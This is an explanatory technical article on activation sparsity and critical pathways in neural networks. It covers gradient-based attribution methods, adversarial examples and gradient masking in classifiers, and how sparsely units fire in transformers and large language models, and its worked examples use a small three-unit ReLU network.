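# Sparse activation and critical pathways in neural networks, and what they mean for prediction and robustness

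## Activations, gradients and paths in a small network

An artificial neural network computes its output through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. With one widely used function, many units output exactly zero on any one input, so a network with millions of units may use only a modest share of them to produce a given answer. Researchers call this activation sparsity. Among the units that do respond, a minority often accounts for most of the output. Some interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, try to identify this minority for a single input and call it a critical pathway.

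Sparsity also interests researchers for security reasons. Changes to an image that are too slight for a person to notice can make a network mislabel it. Some researchers claim that networks with few active units resist such changes better. Another claim is that training a network to resist them makes its computation sparser. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. The concepts behind both are easiest to get right on a network small enough to compute by hand.

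### One network, two inputs

Take a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$$
$$h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 0.5x_2)$$
$$h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$
$$y = 3h_1 + 5h_2 + 0.2h_3$$

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. The multipliers are the weights, and the −1 inside $h_3$ is a bias, a constant that does not depend on the input. Training sets these values in a real network, but this example uses values that keep the arithmetic short.

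| Unit | Activation at (1, 0.5) | Share of $y$ | Activation at (0, 1.6) | Share of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 4 |
| $h_3$ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Output $y$ | | 4.6 | | 4.12 |

The active set for an input is the set of units with non-zero activation on it. This is $h_1$ and $h_3$ at (1, 0.5), and $h_2$ and $h_3$ at (0, 1.6). Two of the three units are active each time, which is hardly sparse, but a single unit supplies nearly all of the output. $h_1$ supplies 98% of it at (1, 0.5), and $h_2$ supplies 97% at (0, 1.6). The number of active units and how much the output depends on a few of them therefore have to be measured separately. The two outputs are fairly close, 4.6 and 4.12, although the dominant path through the network is completely different.

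While the active set stays fixed, each ReLU either passes its total through or outputs zero, so the network computes a linear function of its inputs. Around (1, 0.5) that function is $6.2x_1 - 2.8x_2 - 0.2$, and around (0, 1.6) it is $-4.8x_1 + 2.7x_2 - 0.2$. Units switch on or off at the lines $x_2 = 2x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, which divide the input plane into four regions with one linear function on each. In layered ReLU networks of any size, the pattern of active units determines which linear function applies, as *GLAI* (2025), a paper on faster training, explains.

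### The gradient as a sum over paths

The gradient of the output $y$ consists of one slope for each input, which is how fast $y$ rises as that input rises. A path is a chain of connected units from an input to the output, and its weight is the product of the connection weights along it. This network has six paths. The path from $x_1$ through $h_1$ has weight 2 × 3 = 6, and the path from $x_1$ through $h_3$ has weight 0.2.

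Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, derive the link between paths and gradient by rewriting ReLU($z$) as $z$ times a switch, which is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Substituting this layer by layer expands the output into a sum with one term per path from each input, plus terms for the biases. Each path's term includes the product of all the switches along it, so a single inactive unit makes the term zero. A path counts as active only if every unit on it is active.

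At (1, 0.5), the active paths from $x_1$ have weights 6 and 0.2, so the slope with respect to $x_1$ is 6.2. The active paths from $x_2$ have weights −3 and 0.2, so the slope with respect to $x_2$ is −2.8. The paths through $h_2$, with weights −5 and 2.5, are inactive. At (0, 1.6), the paths through $h_2$ are active and those through $h_1$ are not, so the gradient is (−4.8, 2.7). A small increase in $x_1$ therefore raises the output at (1, 0.5) but lowers it at (0, 1.6).

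For activation functions other than ReLU, the slope of the function at each unit takes the place of the switch. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the general rule as

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{\text{paths } p}\ \prod_{w \in p} w \prod_{z \in p} f'(z)$$

where the $w$ are the weights on path $p$, the $z$ are the totals at its units and $f'$ is the slope of the activation function. Nobody computes a real gradient by listing paths. Ten hidden layers of 100 units each, fully connected, already give $10^{20}$ of them from every single input. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for gradients, arrives at the same sum layer by layer, and the sum alone does not show which paths it came from or how much of it cancelled.

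A unit's slope also differs from its contribution to the output. The slope of $y$ with respect to the activation of $h_2$ is 5, the largest of the three, even at (1, 0.5), where $h_2$ is zero and contributes nothing. Raising $h_2$ directly would change the output strongly. But the total inside $h_2$ is −0.75 there, so a small change of input leaves the unit at zero, and $h_2$ adds nothing to the input gradient. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments, one that returns 1.05 times the stake and another that returns 10 times. The next dollar would earn more in the second. But if the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first has supplied 105,000 of the final 115,000. Ranking units by slope can therefore give the opposite order to ranking them by contribution, so what it means to call a unit "important" depends on which measure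 was used.

### Three ways to score a unit

The simplest way to measure a unit's contribution is to set its activation to zero, recompute everything after it, and record how far the output falls. Researchers call this zeroing or ablation. Doing it for every unit is slow because each one requires a separate run of the network, so many methods use gradient times activation instead. This score estimates the fall by assuming that the slope at the current input stays constant as the activation drops to zero.

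Integrated gradients drops this assumption. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced it to score the inputs of a network. The user picks a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of a signal, such as an all-black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input $x$, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance the input has moved:

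$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the output of the network, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores sum to the difference between $F$ at the input and $F$ at the baseline, a property called completeness. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) extends the method to hidden units and calls the result conductance. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) proves that conductance equals integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, along the path the activations follow as the input moves away from the baseline.

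At (1, 0.5), with zero as the baseline, all three methods assign 4.5, 0 and 0.1 to the three hidden units. They must agree because $y$ is a weighted sum of the hidden activations and each slope is constant.

The choice of baseline can change the scores substantially. If the reference is the input (0, 1.6), with activations of 0, 0.8 and 0.6, the scores at (1, 0.5) become 4.5 for $h_1$, −4 for $h_2$ and −0.02 for $h_3$. They sum to 0.48, the difference between the two outputs. The silent unit, $h_2$, now has a large score because its inactivity is one of the main differences between the input and the reference. Both sets of scores are correct, but the earlier set accounts for the whole output, while this one accounts for the difference in output between two inputs.

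Published methods use different baselines. When Shrikumar and colleagues ablate a unit, they set it to its activation on the reference input, which need not be zero. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) fixes the baseline at zero, so a silent unit receives no credit. It then combines the top-scoring units into a pathway, meaning a union of paths. For network inputs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output close to zero. A near-zero output alone is not enough, because someone could build an image full of structure that scores zero for the label in question.

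The methods no longer agree one layer further back in the same network. For $x_1$ at the input (1, 0.5), with a baseline of zero, gradient times input (the same score applied to an input) is 6.2 × 1 = 6.2. Zeroing $x_1$ lowers the output by only 3.35, from 4.6 to 1.25, because $h_2$ switches on and offsets part of the drop. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives about 6.07, since the slope is 6 until $h_3$ becomes active in the last third of the line. Any unit in an early layer of a deep network is in the same position as $x_1$, because the ReLUs between it and the output switch on or off as its activation changes.

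The scores can differ widely even on simple functions. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function 1 − ReLU(1 − $x$), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x$ = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives $x$ no credit, while zeroing and integrated gradients both give it 1. Gradient times activation can also give too much credit. In an example from Dhamdhere and colleagues, one unit passes on $x$ and the next computes ReLU($x$ − 1). With $x$ = 1.01 the output is only 0.01, but the earlier unit is credited with 1.01. (The paper prints an input just below 1, where the slope would be zero, but the example needs one just above 1.) Zeroing can mislead as well. If units $a$ and $b$ both have activation 1 and the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − $a$ − $b$), zeroing either one alone changes nothing, although zeroing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients gives each unit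 a score of one half.

Ancona and colleagues extended this to a general result about inputs. They compared five methods, including zeroing one feature at a time, gradient times input and integrated gradients, and asked when a method's scores for any subset of features add up to the effect of removing that subset. This happens only where the model behaves linearly, and there all five methods give the same scores.

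Early evidence is mixed on whether the disagreement is large in trained networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters (groups of units that apply the same weights at different places in an image) from an image classifier one at a time, on 100 images. The effect of removal correlated at 0.92 with gradient times activation, 0.79 with conductance and only 0.07 with activation alone. They caution that removing filters one at a time resembles taking a gradient, which favours gradient times activation. Shrikumar and colleagues silenced a tenth of the units in a layer together, in a small classifier of handwritten digits. Integrated gradients and a simple gradient score predicted the combined effect with almost identical errors, but the researchers do not expect this result to hold for other networks.

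Theory has not settled which attribution method is best either. Sundararajan and colleagues derived integrated gradients from a list of desirable properties, but other researchers later found counterexamples to the claim that it is the only method with those properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, restored the uniqueness under several alternative sets of axioms, so the choice of method depends on which axioms one accepts. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a unit's effect over all combinations of the others, is another candidate. A contribution score always needs to be reported with its method and baseline.

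### Inputs built to cause errors

Suppose the small network labels an input A if $y$ is above 4 and B otherwise. The input (1, 0.5) gives $y$ = 4.6, so the network correctly labels it A. Someone who wants to change the label may change $x_1$ and $x_2$ by at most 0.1 each. The gradient is (6.2, −2.8), so lowering $x_1$ and raising $x_2$ both reduce $y$. At (0.9, 0.6), $y$ is 3.7 and the label changes to B.

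This is an adversarial example. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines one as an altered input that is within a small distance of the original and that the classifier gets wrong. For images, distance is often measured as the largest change to any pixel.

One step was enough here because the active set stays the same throughout the permitted square. In a deep network it changes along the way, and the standard test attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), therefore takes many small steps in the direction that increases the error and pulls the input back inside the limit whenever a step leaves it. Adversarial training uses such attacks as teaching material. At each round it searches for the worst permitted change to every training input, and then adjusts the weights to get the altered inputs right:

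$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} \ell(x + \delta,\, t;\, \theta)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\delta$ for the change, $\epsilon$ for the limit on each component of $\delta$, $t$ for the correct label and $\ell$ for the size of the error. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts adversarial training among the most promising defences but notes that it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

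An attack that follows gradients can also fail on a network that isn't robust. Suppose the small network has a last step that rounds $y$ to a whole number. The input (1, 0.5) now gives 5 and (0.9, 0.6) gives 4, so the labels are unchanged and the adversarial example is still there. But the rounded output is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient there is zero, PGD has no direction to follow, and the network would appear robust in a test with PGD. This effect is called gradient masking. Defences that depend on it exploit a weakness of certain attacks and leave the errors in place, as *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out.

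The remedy is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Athalye and colleagues run the network unchanged but compute the gradient as if a smooth function replaced the step that masks it. For the rounding step, using the unrounded $y$ recovers the gradient (6.2, −2.8). With this and related techniques, they showed that seven of nine defences at one 2018 conference had relied on masked gradients.

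Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of gradient obfuscation. A single-step attack may beat a many-step attack, or an attack without access to the network's internals may beat one with full access. Random search may find errors that gradient attacks miss. Attacks may not succeed more often when larger changes to the input are permitted, or may sometimes fail even when the change is unlimited. Many later evaluations have taken the absence of these signs to mean that a defense does not obfuscate gradients, which Athalye and colleagues did not claim. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

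The gradient of a ReLU network omits every path through an inactive unit. A design that makes more units inactive may therefore mask the gradient, giving a gradient-based attack less information without removing any adversarial examples.

### What "robust" can refer to

The small network also illustrates the difference between three properties that are all called robustness. In this field, the word usually refers to the worst case, where a prediction is robust if no permitted change to the input, however carefully chosen, alters it. At (1, 0.5), with each input allowed to change by up to 0.1, the network is not robust in this sense, because moving to (0.9, 0.6) changes the label. "Robustness" without a qualifier means this worst-case property.

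Robustness to ordinary corruption or shift is robustness to changes that no attacker chose, such as sensor noise, blur or photographs from a different camera. If the change to (1, 0.5) is drawn at random from the same permitted square, the label flips only about 6.5% of the time. A network can do well on such a test and still fail against an attacker, so results on noisy images are weak evidence about the worst case.

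The robustness of an explanation is separate from the robustness of the prediction it explains. The network outputs 0.162 at (0.51, 1) and 0.148 at (0.49, 1), so it labels both points B by a clear margin. Moving from the first point to the second, the input crosses the line $x_2 = 2x_1$, where $h_1$ becomes inactive, $h_2$ becomes active, and the gradient jumps from (6.2, −2.8) to (−4.8, 2.7). In a gradient-based explanation, $x_1$ would therefore be evidence for a higher output at the first point and for a lower output at the second, although the points are only 0.02 apart.

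## How few units are active, and how the active set changes with the input

In the three-unit network, two units (67%) were active on each input. The share is usually lower in large trained networks, but published figures range from about 3% to more than half. Much of that spread comes from researchers counting different things.

### What the percentage counts

The usual measure of activation sparsity is the share of units that are active. For a layer of $n$ units with activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the active share on input $x$ is

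$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\,\big|\{i : a_i(x) \neq 0\}\big|$$

and researchers usually report its average over many inputs. Some give the silent share instead, so "95% sparse" and "5% active" can describe the same layer.

A network has weight sparsity when many of its weights are zero, often because someone pruned the least useful connections after training. A pruned connection is missing for every input, whereas activation sparsity leaves all the weights in place and the input determines which of them matter. A network can have either kind of sparsity without the other.

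Sparse activations can also be a design choice. Price, Daultry Ball and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Initialization with Sparsity Inducing Activations*, studied a shifted ReLU, which outputs zero until a unit's total input exceeds a threshold. With random starting weights, these totals are roughly normally distributed around zero, so an ordinary ReLU outputs zero for about half the units, and a threshold of about one standard deviation raises that share to about 85%. Networks 100 layers deep failed to train reliably with the shifted function even when only 60% of units were inactive, because the size of the signal tends to grow exponentially from layer to layer. Capping each unit's output solved this. With 85% of units inactive, the capped networks classified handwritten digits as accurately as ordinary ReLU networks. Capped networks that classified small photographs kept full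 accuracy with up to 70% of units inactive and lost about four percentage points at 85%.

Activation sparsity means that most units output zero, and derivative sparsity means that the activation function has zero slope at most units. The two coincide under ReLU, where a unit with zero output also has zero slope, but they can differ when the output is capped. A capped unit whose total input is above the cap has a positive output but zero slope, so the paths through it add nothing to the gradient. A network with most units at the cap would have dense activations and sparse derivatives.

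Most current language models use smooth activation functions, such as SiLU and GELU, whose outputs are hardly ever exactly zero. An activation sparsity figure for such a model therefore means little without the cutoff below which a unit counts as inactive. SiLU, which multiplies the total $z$ by $1/(1+e^{-z})$, gives −0.14 at $z = -3$ and −0.015 at $z = -6$. With a cutoff of 0.2 in absolute value, both units count as inactive, but with 0.1 only the second does, and with 0.01 neither does. GELU gives −0.004 at $z = -3$, so a cutoff chosen for one function does not carry over to the other.

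### Five percent per input, with every unit in use

The average share of active units does not show whether the inactive units are dead, meaning inactive on every input, so a low share does not establish that most of a network is superfluous. Consider three layers of 100 units, each with five units active on any input, and 20 equally common kinds of input. In layer A, the same five units respond to every input. In layer B, each kind of input activates its own separate group of five. In layer C, five random units respond to each new input.

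| Layer | Active on each input | Overlap between two inputs of different kinds | Active at least once over 20 inputs, one of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: same five units | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| B: separate groups | 5% | 0% | 100% |
| C: random units | 5% | about 3% | about 64% |

Overlap here is the number of units active on both inputs divided by the number active on at least one (Jaccard similarity). The 64% for layer C is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, and it would exceed 99% after 100 inputs.

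Deleting the 95 dead units in layer A would change no outputs, while deleting any one unit from layer B would affect one input in twenty. The averages still agree, because the mean share of units active per input and the mean share of inputs on which a unit is active both count the same pairs of unit and input, so they are always equal. To tell the layers apart, researchers have to count how often each unit is active or compare the active sets of different inputs.

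### Transformers with ReLU

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) counted active units in transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Text transformers process tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each layer has an attention block, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which sends each token separately through a wide hidden layer. Li and colleagues counted activations in this hidden layer, so one "input" in their figures is a single token in its context.

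They mainly studied T5, a language model trained to fill gaps in web text, and ViT, an image classifier that works on patches of an image. ViT normally uses GELU, which they replaced with ReLU to get activations of exactly zero. This lowered ViT's accuracy from 47.78% to 47.58% on a task with about 21,000 classes.

The base version of T5 has 24 feed-forward blocks with 3,072 hidden units each. About half the units were active before training. After training, an average of 2.7% were active, or about 83 units per block (the abstract gives 3.0%), and the share ranged from 1.1% to 12.0% across blocks. The average for a trained ViT was 6.3%. A larger share of units was active in the first and last few layers than in the middle ones, and the shares were almost the same on text from outside the training set as on the training text.

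Larger models had a smaller percentage of active units. In a T5 with 32 layers, many of the middle layers had fewer than 1% of units active. Widening the hidden layer also lowered the percentage, but it raised the number of units active for each token.

Li and colleagues also checked for dead units by recording how often each unit in the first block of a trained T5 was active over 409,600 tokens, and found none. A few units responded to around half of all tokens, while 93.5% responded to fewer than a tenth. The least active unit responded to about 0.001%, or roughly four tokens. The other blocks looked similar. T5 is therefore unlike layer A, although its units vary far more in how often they are active than the units in layers B or C.

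Li and colleagues ran three controls with ViT to test whether the sparsity came from the data. In the first, they replaced some or all of the image labels with random ones, in case meaningful labels were producing compact representations. In the second, they replaced the images with random pixels. Every layer still ended with under 10% of units active in both controls. In the third, they generated endless random images with random labels, so that the network never saw the same example twice and could not fit a limited training set. Some middle layers then had roughly 10% to 20% of units active, clearly more than with real images but well below the 50% they started with.

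The data therefore affects how sparse the network becomes. Li and colleagues conclude only that none of labels, natural images or surplus capacity fully explains the sparsity, and they suspect that the training process itself contributes to it.

### Language models without exact zeros

Feed-forward blocks in current language models usually contain a gate. Each hidden unit holds the product of two numbers computed from the same input vector $x$:

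$$h_i = (W_u x)_i \cdot \sigma\big((W_g x)_i\big)$$

Here $W_u$ and $W_g$ are weight matrices and $\sigma$ is SiLU or GELU. The product is small if either factor is small, but it is almost never exactly zero.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, asked how many activation values they could set to zero before the model got noticeably worse. Their top-p rule ranks the values in a layer by absolute size and keeps the largest until these add up to at least a fraction $p$ of the total. Suppose ten units have absolute values 5, 2, 1, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which sum to 10. With $p$ = 0.8 the rule keeps three units and zeroes 70%, and with $p$ = 0.9 it keeps five and zeroes half.

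They tested a range of values for $p$, applying the same value to every layer each time, and measured average accuracy on nine tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They define a model's critical sparsity as the highest zeroed share at which it kept at least 99% of its original accuracy. The table gives critical sparsity for some of their models, rounded to whole percentages. The instruction-tuned versions were trained further to follow requests.

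| Model | Hidden units zeroed, pretrained | Hidden units zeroed, instruction-tuned | Gate values zeroed, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 50% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 84% | 68% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44% | 45% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 62% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 47% | 44% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 72% | 69% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66% | 69% | 41% |

These values are not directly comparable with the 97% of silent units in T5, so the difference does not show that language models have become denser. The T5 figure counts units that output exactly zero, which can be skipped without changing the result. Critical sparsity measures the share of units that can be zeroed with a loss of 1%, including some with small but nonzero activations. A ReLU model's critical sparsity could therefore exceed its share of silent units, since it might also work without some weakly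 active ones. Szatkowski and colleagues regard their values as lower bounds, because a rule tuned to each layer might zero more units.

Larger models tend to tolerate more sparsity, although the increase isn't steady. Before instruction tuning, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters (weights and biases) tolerates more than the 32-billion version. The researchers expect the largest commercial models to be sparser still, but they are extrapolating from open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

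The choice of rule had little effect in their comparisons. Keeping a fixed number of units gave almost the same results as top-p, while a cutoff relative to the largest value did worse in some settings. Top-p has a weakness when one activation is enormous. If the largest value in the example above were 50 instead of 5, it would exceed 90% of the total, and the rule would zero the other nine even if they mattered to the output. Szatkowski and colleagues suspect that such outliers explain a few unusually sparse layers in the largest Gemma model.

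In mixture-of-experts models, the feed-forward layers consist of many separate blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few. The Qwen3 model that Szatkowski and colleagues tested uses 8 of 128 experts for each token, so 94% are inactive by design. The selected experts tolerate at least about as much zeroing as the feed-forward blocks of ordinary models. A sparsity percentage for such a model could therefore refer to all experts or only to the selected ones.

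### How the active set follows the context

If the active set is small and predictable, a computer can skip the rest of the network. *Deja Vu* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the term contextual sparsity to mean that, for each input, a small set of units and attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block) gives approximately the same output as the full model. The paper tested this on OPT, a family of ReLU language models with up to 175 billion parameters, by running each example twice. The first run recorded which units and heads produced large outputs, and the second used only those. Predictions stayed similar with up to 95% of the feed-forward units and 80% of the heads switched off, which together make up about 85% of the model's parameters.

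Running the full model first to find the active units saves no computation, so Liu and colleagues trained a small two-layer network for each block to predict which units would be needed. Each transformer layer changes a token's vector only slightly, so the predictor for the next layer can work from the current layer's input while the current layer is still computing. On the 175-billion-parameter model, average accuracy held steady until 75% of the parameters were skipped, and text generation ran about twice as fast as with Nvidia's optimised software. The two-run test had reached 85%, and the ten-point difference is presumably due to imperfect prediction. On BLOOM, which uses GELU, the team skipped only 30% of the feed-forward units and attributed the lower figure to the activation function.

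When Liu and colleagues chose the units using only the token's initial vector, before any layer had added information about the surrounding words, accuracy fell even when they skipped only half the parameters. The same word therefore needs different units in different sentences. They also confirmed that different examples use different parts of the model, so units that are unnecessary for one example may be necessary for another.

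This matters when a server processes requests in a batch, because it has to load the weights of every unit that any request needs. Liu and colleagues found that the number of units needed grew more slowly than the batch size. They took this as a sign that some units serve many inputs while others are rarely used. Slow growth alone is weak evidence for that, because the total cannot exceed 100% of the units and so its growth has to flatten out. In layer C no unit is favoured, yet 20 inputs together activate only 64 units, where proportional growth would give 100. The counts for individual units in T5 are better evidence of unequal use.

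Those counts also give a rough estimate of how many units a whole passage activates. In the first block of T5, 99% of units were active on more than 1% of tokens. If tokens were independent draws, each of these units would have at most a $0.99^{512}$ chance, or about 0.6%, of staying inactive throughout a 512-token passage. A page or so of text would therefore activate nearly the whole block, even though each token activates only a few percent of it. The real share is probably smaller, because tokens in one passage are related.

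Szatkowski and colleagues studied LLaDA, a diffusion language model that drafts all positions of a text in parallel and refines them over many steps. They measured how much the sets of units that top-p kept at different steps overlapped while the model wrote code. The overlap between neighbouring steps stayed fairly constant, but the overlap with the first step fell quickly. Even neighbouring sets differed too much for the model to reuse one at the next step, except perhaps in the earliest layers. For ordinary language models, which write one token at a time, they cite earlier work that found the set of active units relatively stable after the model has read the prompt.

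### Which tasks suffer when units are skipped

In *Sirius*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether that stability is enough for harder tasks. They zeroed half of the hidden units in Llama 3 8B. In one method, they used the prompt to choose one set of units for the whole answer. In the other, they chose a new set for every token, based on the size of the gate values.

| Task | Full model | Set fixed after the prompt | New set for each token |
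|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (ROUGE score) | 0.124 | 0.114 | 0.117 |
| Questions about a given text | 62% | 66% | 66% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76% | 39% | 59% |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 56% | 21% | 46% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62% | 56% | 53% |

Performance on summarizing and answering questions about a given text held steady or improved slightly, while performance on mathematics and code fell sharply. Both methods zero half the units, so the gap between 39% and 59% in mathematics suggests that the necessary units change as a calculation proceeds. But the two methods also rank units differently, which may explain part of the gap. On general knowledge, the fixed set did slightly better.

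These results are more compatible with the tolerance figures than they look. Llama 3.1 8B, a closely related model, tolerated zeroing only 34% of its gate values, so a method that selects half the units by gate value exceeded that limit. The nine tasks behind the tolerance figures also rarely require long answers, in which one early mistake can make the rest wrong. But size did not protect the model as those figures might suggest. With about half its parameters skipped, Llama 3 70B did worse on school mathematics than the complete 8B model, despite using more than four times as many parameters.

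Zhou and colleagues then ran the full and the reduced 8B model side by side and replaced the reduced model's least plausible tokens with those of the full one. Replacing 6% of tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy in mathematics, and replacing 11% recovered all of it. Half the units were apparently enough for most steps of a solution, and accuracy fell because a few tokens needed more. The average effect over all tokens can therefore be small even when the final answer is wrong.

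### Predictable inputs and learned gates

The share of active units might depend on how difficult the input is. In *The Dragon Hatchling*, Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025) observed something of this kind in a language model whose design borrows from networks of biological neurons. Its activations are zero or positive, so counting the active units requires no threshold. They trained a version with four layers and 65,536 neurons on a sequence of letters with a fixed 13-letter opening followed by a random eight-letter word, repeated eight times. While the model processed the new word, 4.0% to 7.5% of activations in one layer were non-zero. During the repetitions, this fell to about 2.5%.

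Kosowski and colleagues conclude that predictable input activates fewer neurons. However, they tested one small model on one artificial task, in which the word becomes predictable only through repetition. The opening never changes, so a trained model should be able to predict it as well, yet the higher layers were active there too. Repetition may therefore explain the drop in activity better than predictability does.

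A network can also learn directly when to switch each unit off. Ale, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Switchable Activation Networks*, introduce a method called SWAN that gives every unit a gate with a value $p_i(x)$ between 0 and 1. When the finished network runs, the unit counts only if its gate reaches a threshold $\tau$, commonly 0.5:

$$\tilde{h}_i(x) = \begin{cases} h_i(x) & \text{if } p_i(x) \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

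A hard on/off gate has no useful gradient, so training computes gradients as if the gate were continuous. An added penalty grows with the sum of the gate values, so a unit stays on only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. On handwritten digits, the share of active units fell to 3% over 100 rounds of training, while accuracy stayed near 100%.

It is unclear whether those 3% differ from one digit to the next. Ale and colleagues describe the gates as dependent on the input, but their definition also allows a gate to be a single learned number, which would be the same for every image. They do not report how often a gate is open for some images and closed for others. For deployment, they remove the units that are persistently off and keep a smaller fixed network. This loses nothing only if those units are dead, as in layer A. Counting how often each gate opens across the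 test images, as Li and colleagues did for the units of T5, would show whether the method has learned a fixed set of active units or one that changes with the input.

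## Whether a few activations carry most of the gradient

Counting active units gives the same weight to a unit that outputs 0.01 as to one that outputs 10. Researchers often use gradients to measure how much each unit matters, and a common claim is that a few activations carry most of the gradient. The claim is ambiguous because "the gradient" at a hidden unit can mean any of three quantities.

The gradient of the training loss measures how fast the network's error would change if a unit's activation changed, and training uses it to adjust the weights. The gradient of one output, such as the score for "cat", measures how fast that score would change. Multiplying this second gradient by the activation estimates the unit's contribution to the score.

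In a network with one output, the loss gradient is the output gradient times a common factor, so each unit's share is the same in both. With a thousand outputs, the loss gradient is the sum of the gradients of all the scores, each weighted by its error. The loss gradient shrinks towards zero when the network classifies an example correctly and confidently, even at the units that contribute most to the output.

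It also matters whether the slope refers to a unit's activation or to the total inside the unit, before ReLU. The three-unit network from the beginning gives these values at (1, 0.5), with each unit's share of the column in brackets:

| Unit | Slope of $y$ at the activation | Slope of $y$ at the total | Gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 3 (37%) | 3 (94%) | 4.5 (98%) |
| $h_2$ | 5 (61%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
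| $h_3$ | 0.2 (2%) | 0.2 (6%) | 0.1 (2%) |

### Silent units, and active ones that hardly matter

The middle column shows zero for $h_2$ because an inactive ReLU unit has slope zero and passes no gradient back. The weights into that unit therefore receive no update from this input. Activation sparsity accounts for some of the concentration of gradients in a ReLU network.

An active unit can also have almost no effect downstream. Its outgoing weights may be small, like the 0.2 on $h_3$. The units it feeds may all be inactive, which makes its gradient exactly zero. Its effects along different paths may also cancel.

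Trained models also contain components like $h_2$, with a large gradient but a small contribution. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) documents a case in Gemma 4, a Google model that accepts images as well as text. On image prompts, the standard backward pass amplified the gradient 11 to 206 times. Blocking the gradient through the feed-forward outputs at image tokens in layers 19 to 21 reduced the amplification to about 7 times. Yet zeroing those outputs in the forward pass raised the loss only from 0.653 to 0.697, whereas zeroing the outputs at text tokens in the same layers raised it to 1.33.

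### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the smallest share of units that holds a stated share, say 90%, of the absolute total. If $q_{(1)}, q_{(2)}, \dots$ are the values in a layer of $n$ units, ordered from largest to smallest in absolute size, then

$$C_{90} = \frac{1}{n}\min\Big\{k : \sum_{i=1}^{k} |q_{(i)}| \ge 0.9 \sum_{i=1}^{n} |q_i|\Big\}$$

A low value means the gradient or the contributions are concentrated. The definition applies equally to weights and to whole paths, although cancellation is a bigger problem for paths.

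Suppose five units contribute +5, −4, +0.5, −0.3 and +0.2 to an output. The two largest contributions account for 90% of the sum of absolute values, but they add up to only 1.0 of the 1.4 output. The three smaller ones supply the other 29% of the output, though they make up only 10% of the absolute total. Keeping only the largest unit would give 5, more than three times the true output.

For the same five numbers, the share held by the largest depends on the measure. If only positive contributions count, the first unit alone accounts for 88% of the total. If the values are squared, the top two account for 99%. Squaring gives large values much more weight. For example, with one value of 10 and ten values of 1, the ten small values make up half of the absolute total but only 9% of the squared total.

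Measuring $C_{90}$ as a share of all units can also make contributions look concentrated when they are spread evenly across the active units. In a layer where 5% of units are active and all of them contribute equally, 4.5% of all units account for 90% of the total. It therefore helps to report $C_{90}$ among active units as well as among all units.

### Training on one to four percent of the gradient

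The best-known early evidence that loss gradients are concentrated is indirect. *meProp* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2017) trained networks while discarding nearly all of the gradient. The forward pass is unchanged. In the backward pass, the method computes the loss gradient with respect to a layer's weighted sums for one training example, keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. With $k$ = 2, the gradient (0.1, −0.4, 0.05, 0.3) becomes (0, −0.4, 0, 0.3). The method uses this sparse gradient to update the layer's weights and to compute the gradient for the layer below. That gradient is dense again, because each unit whose entry was kept connects to all the units below it, so the method repeats the selection at every layer.

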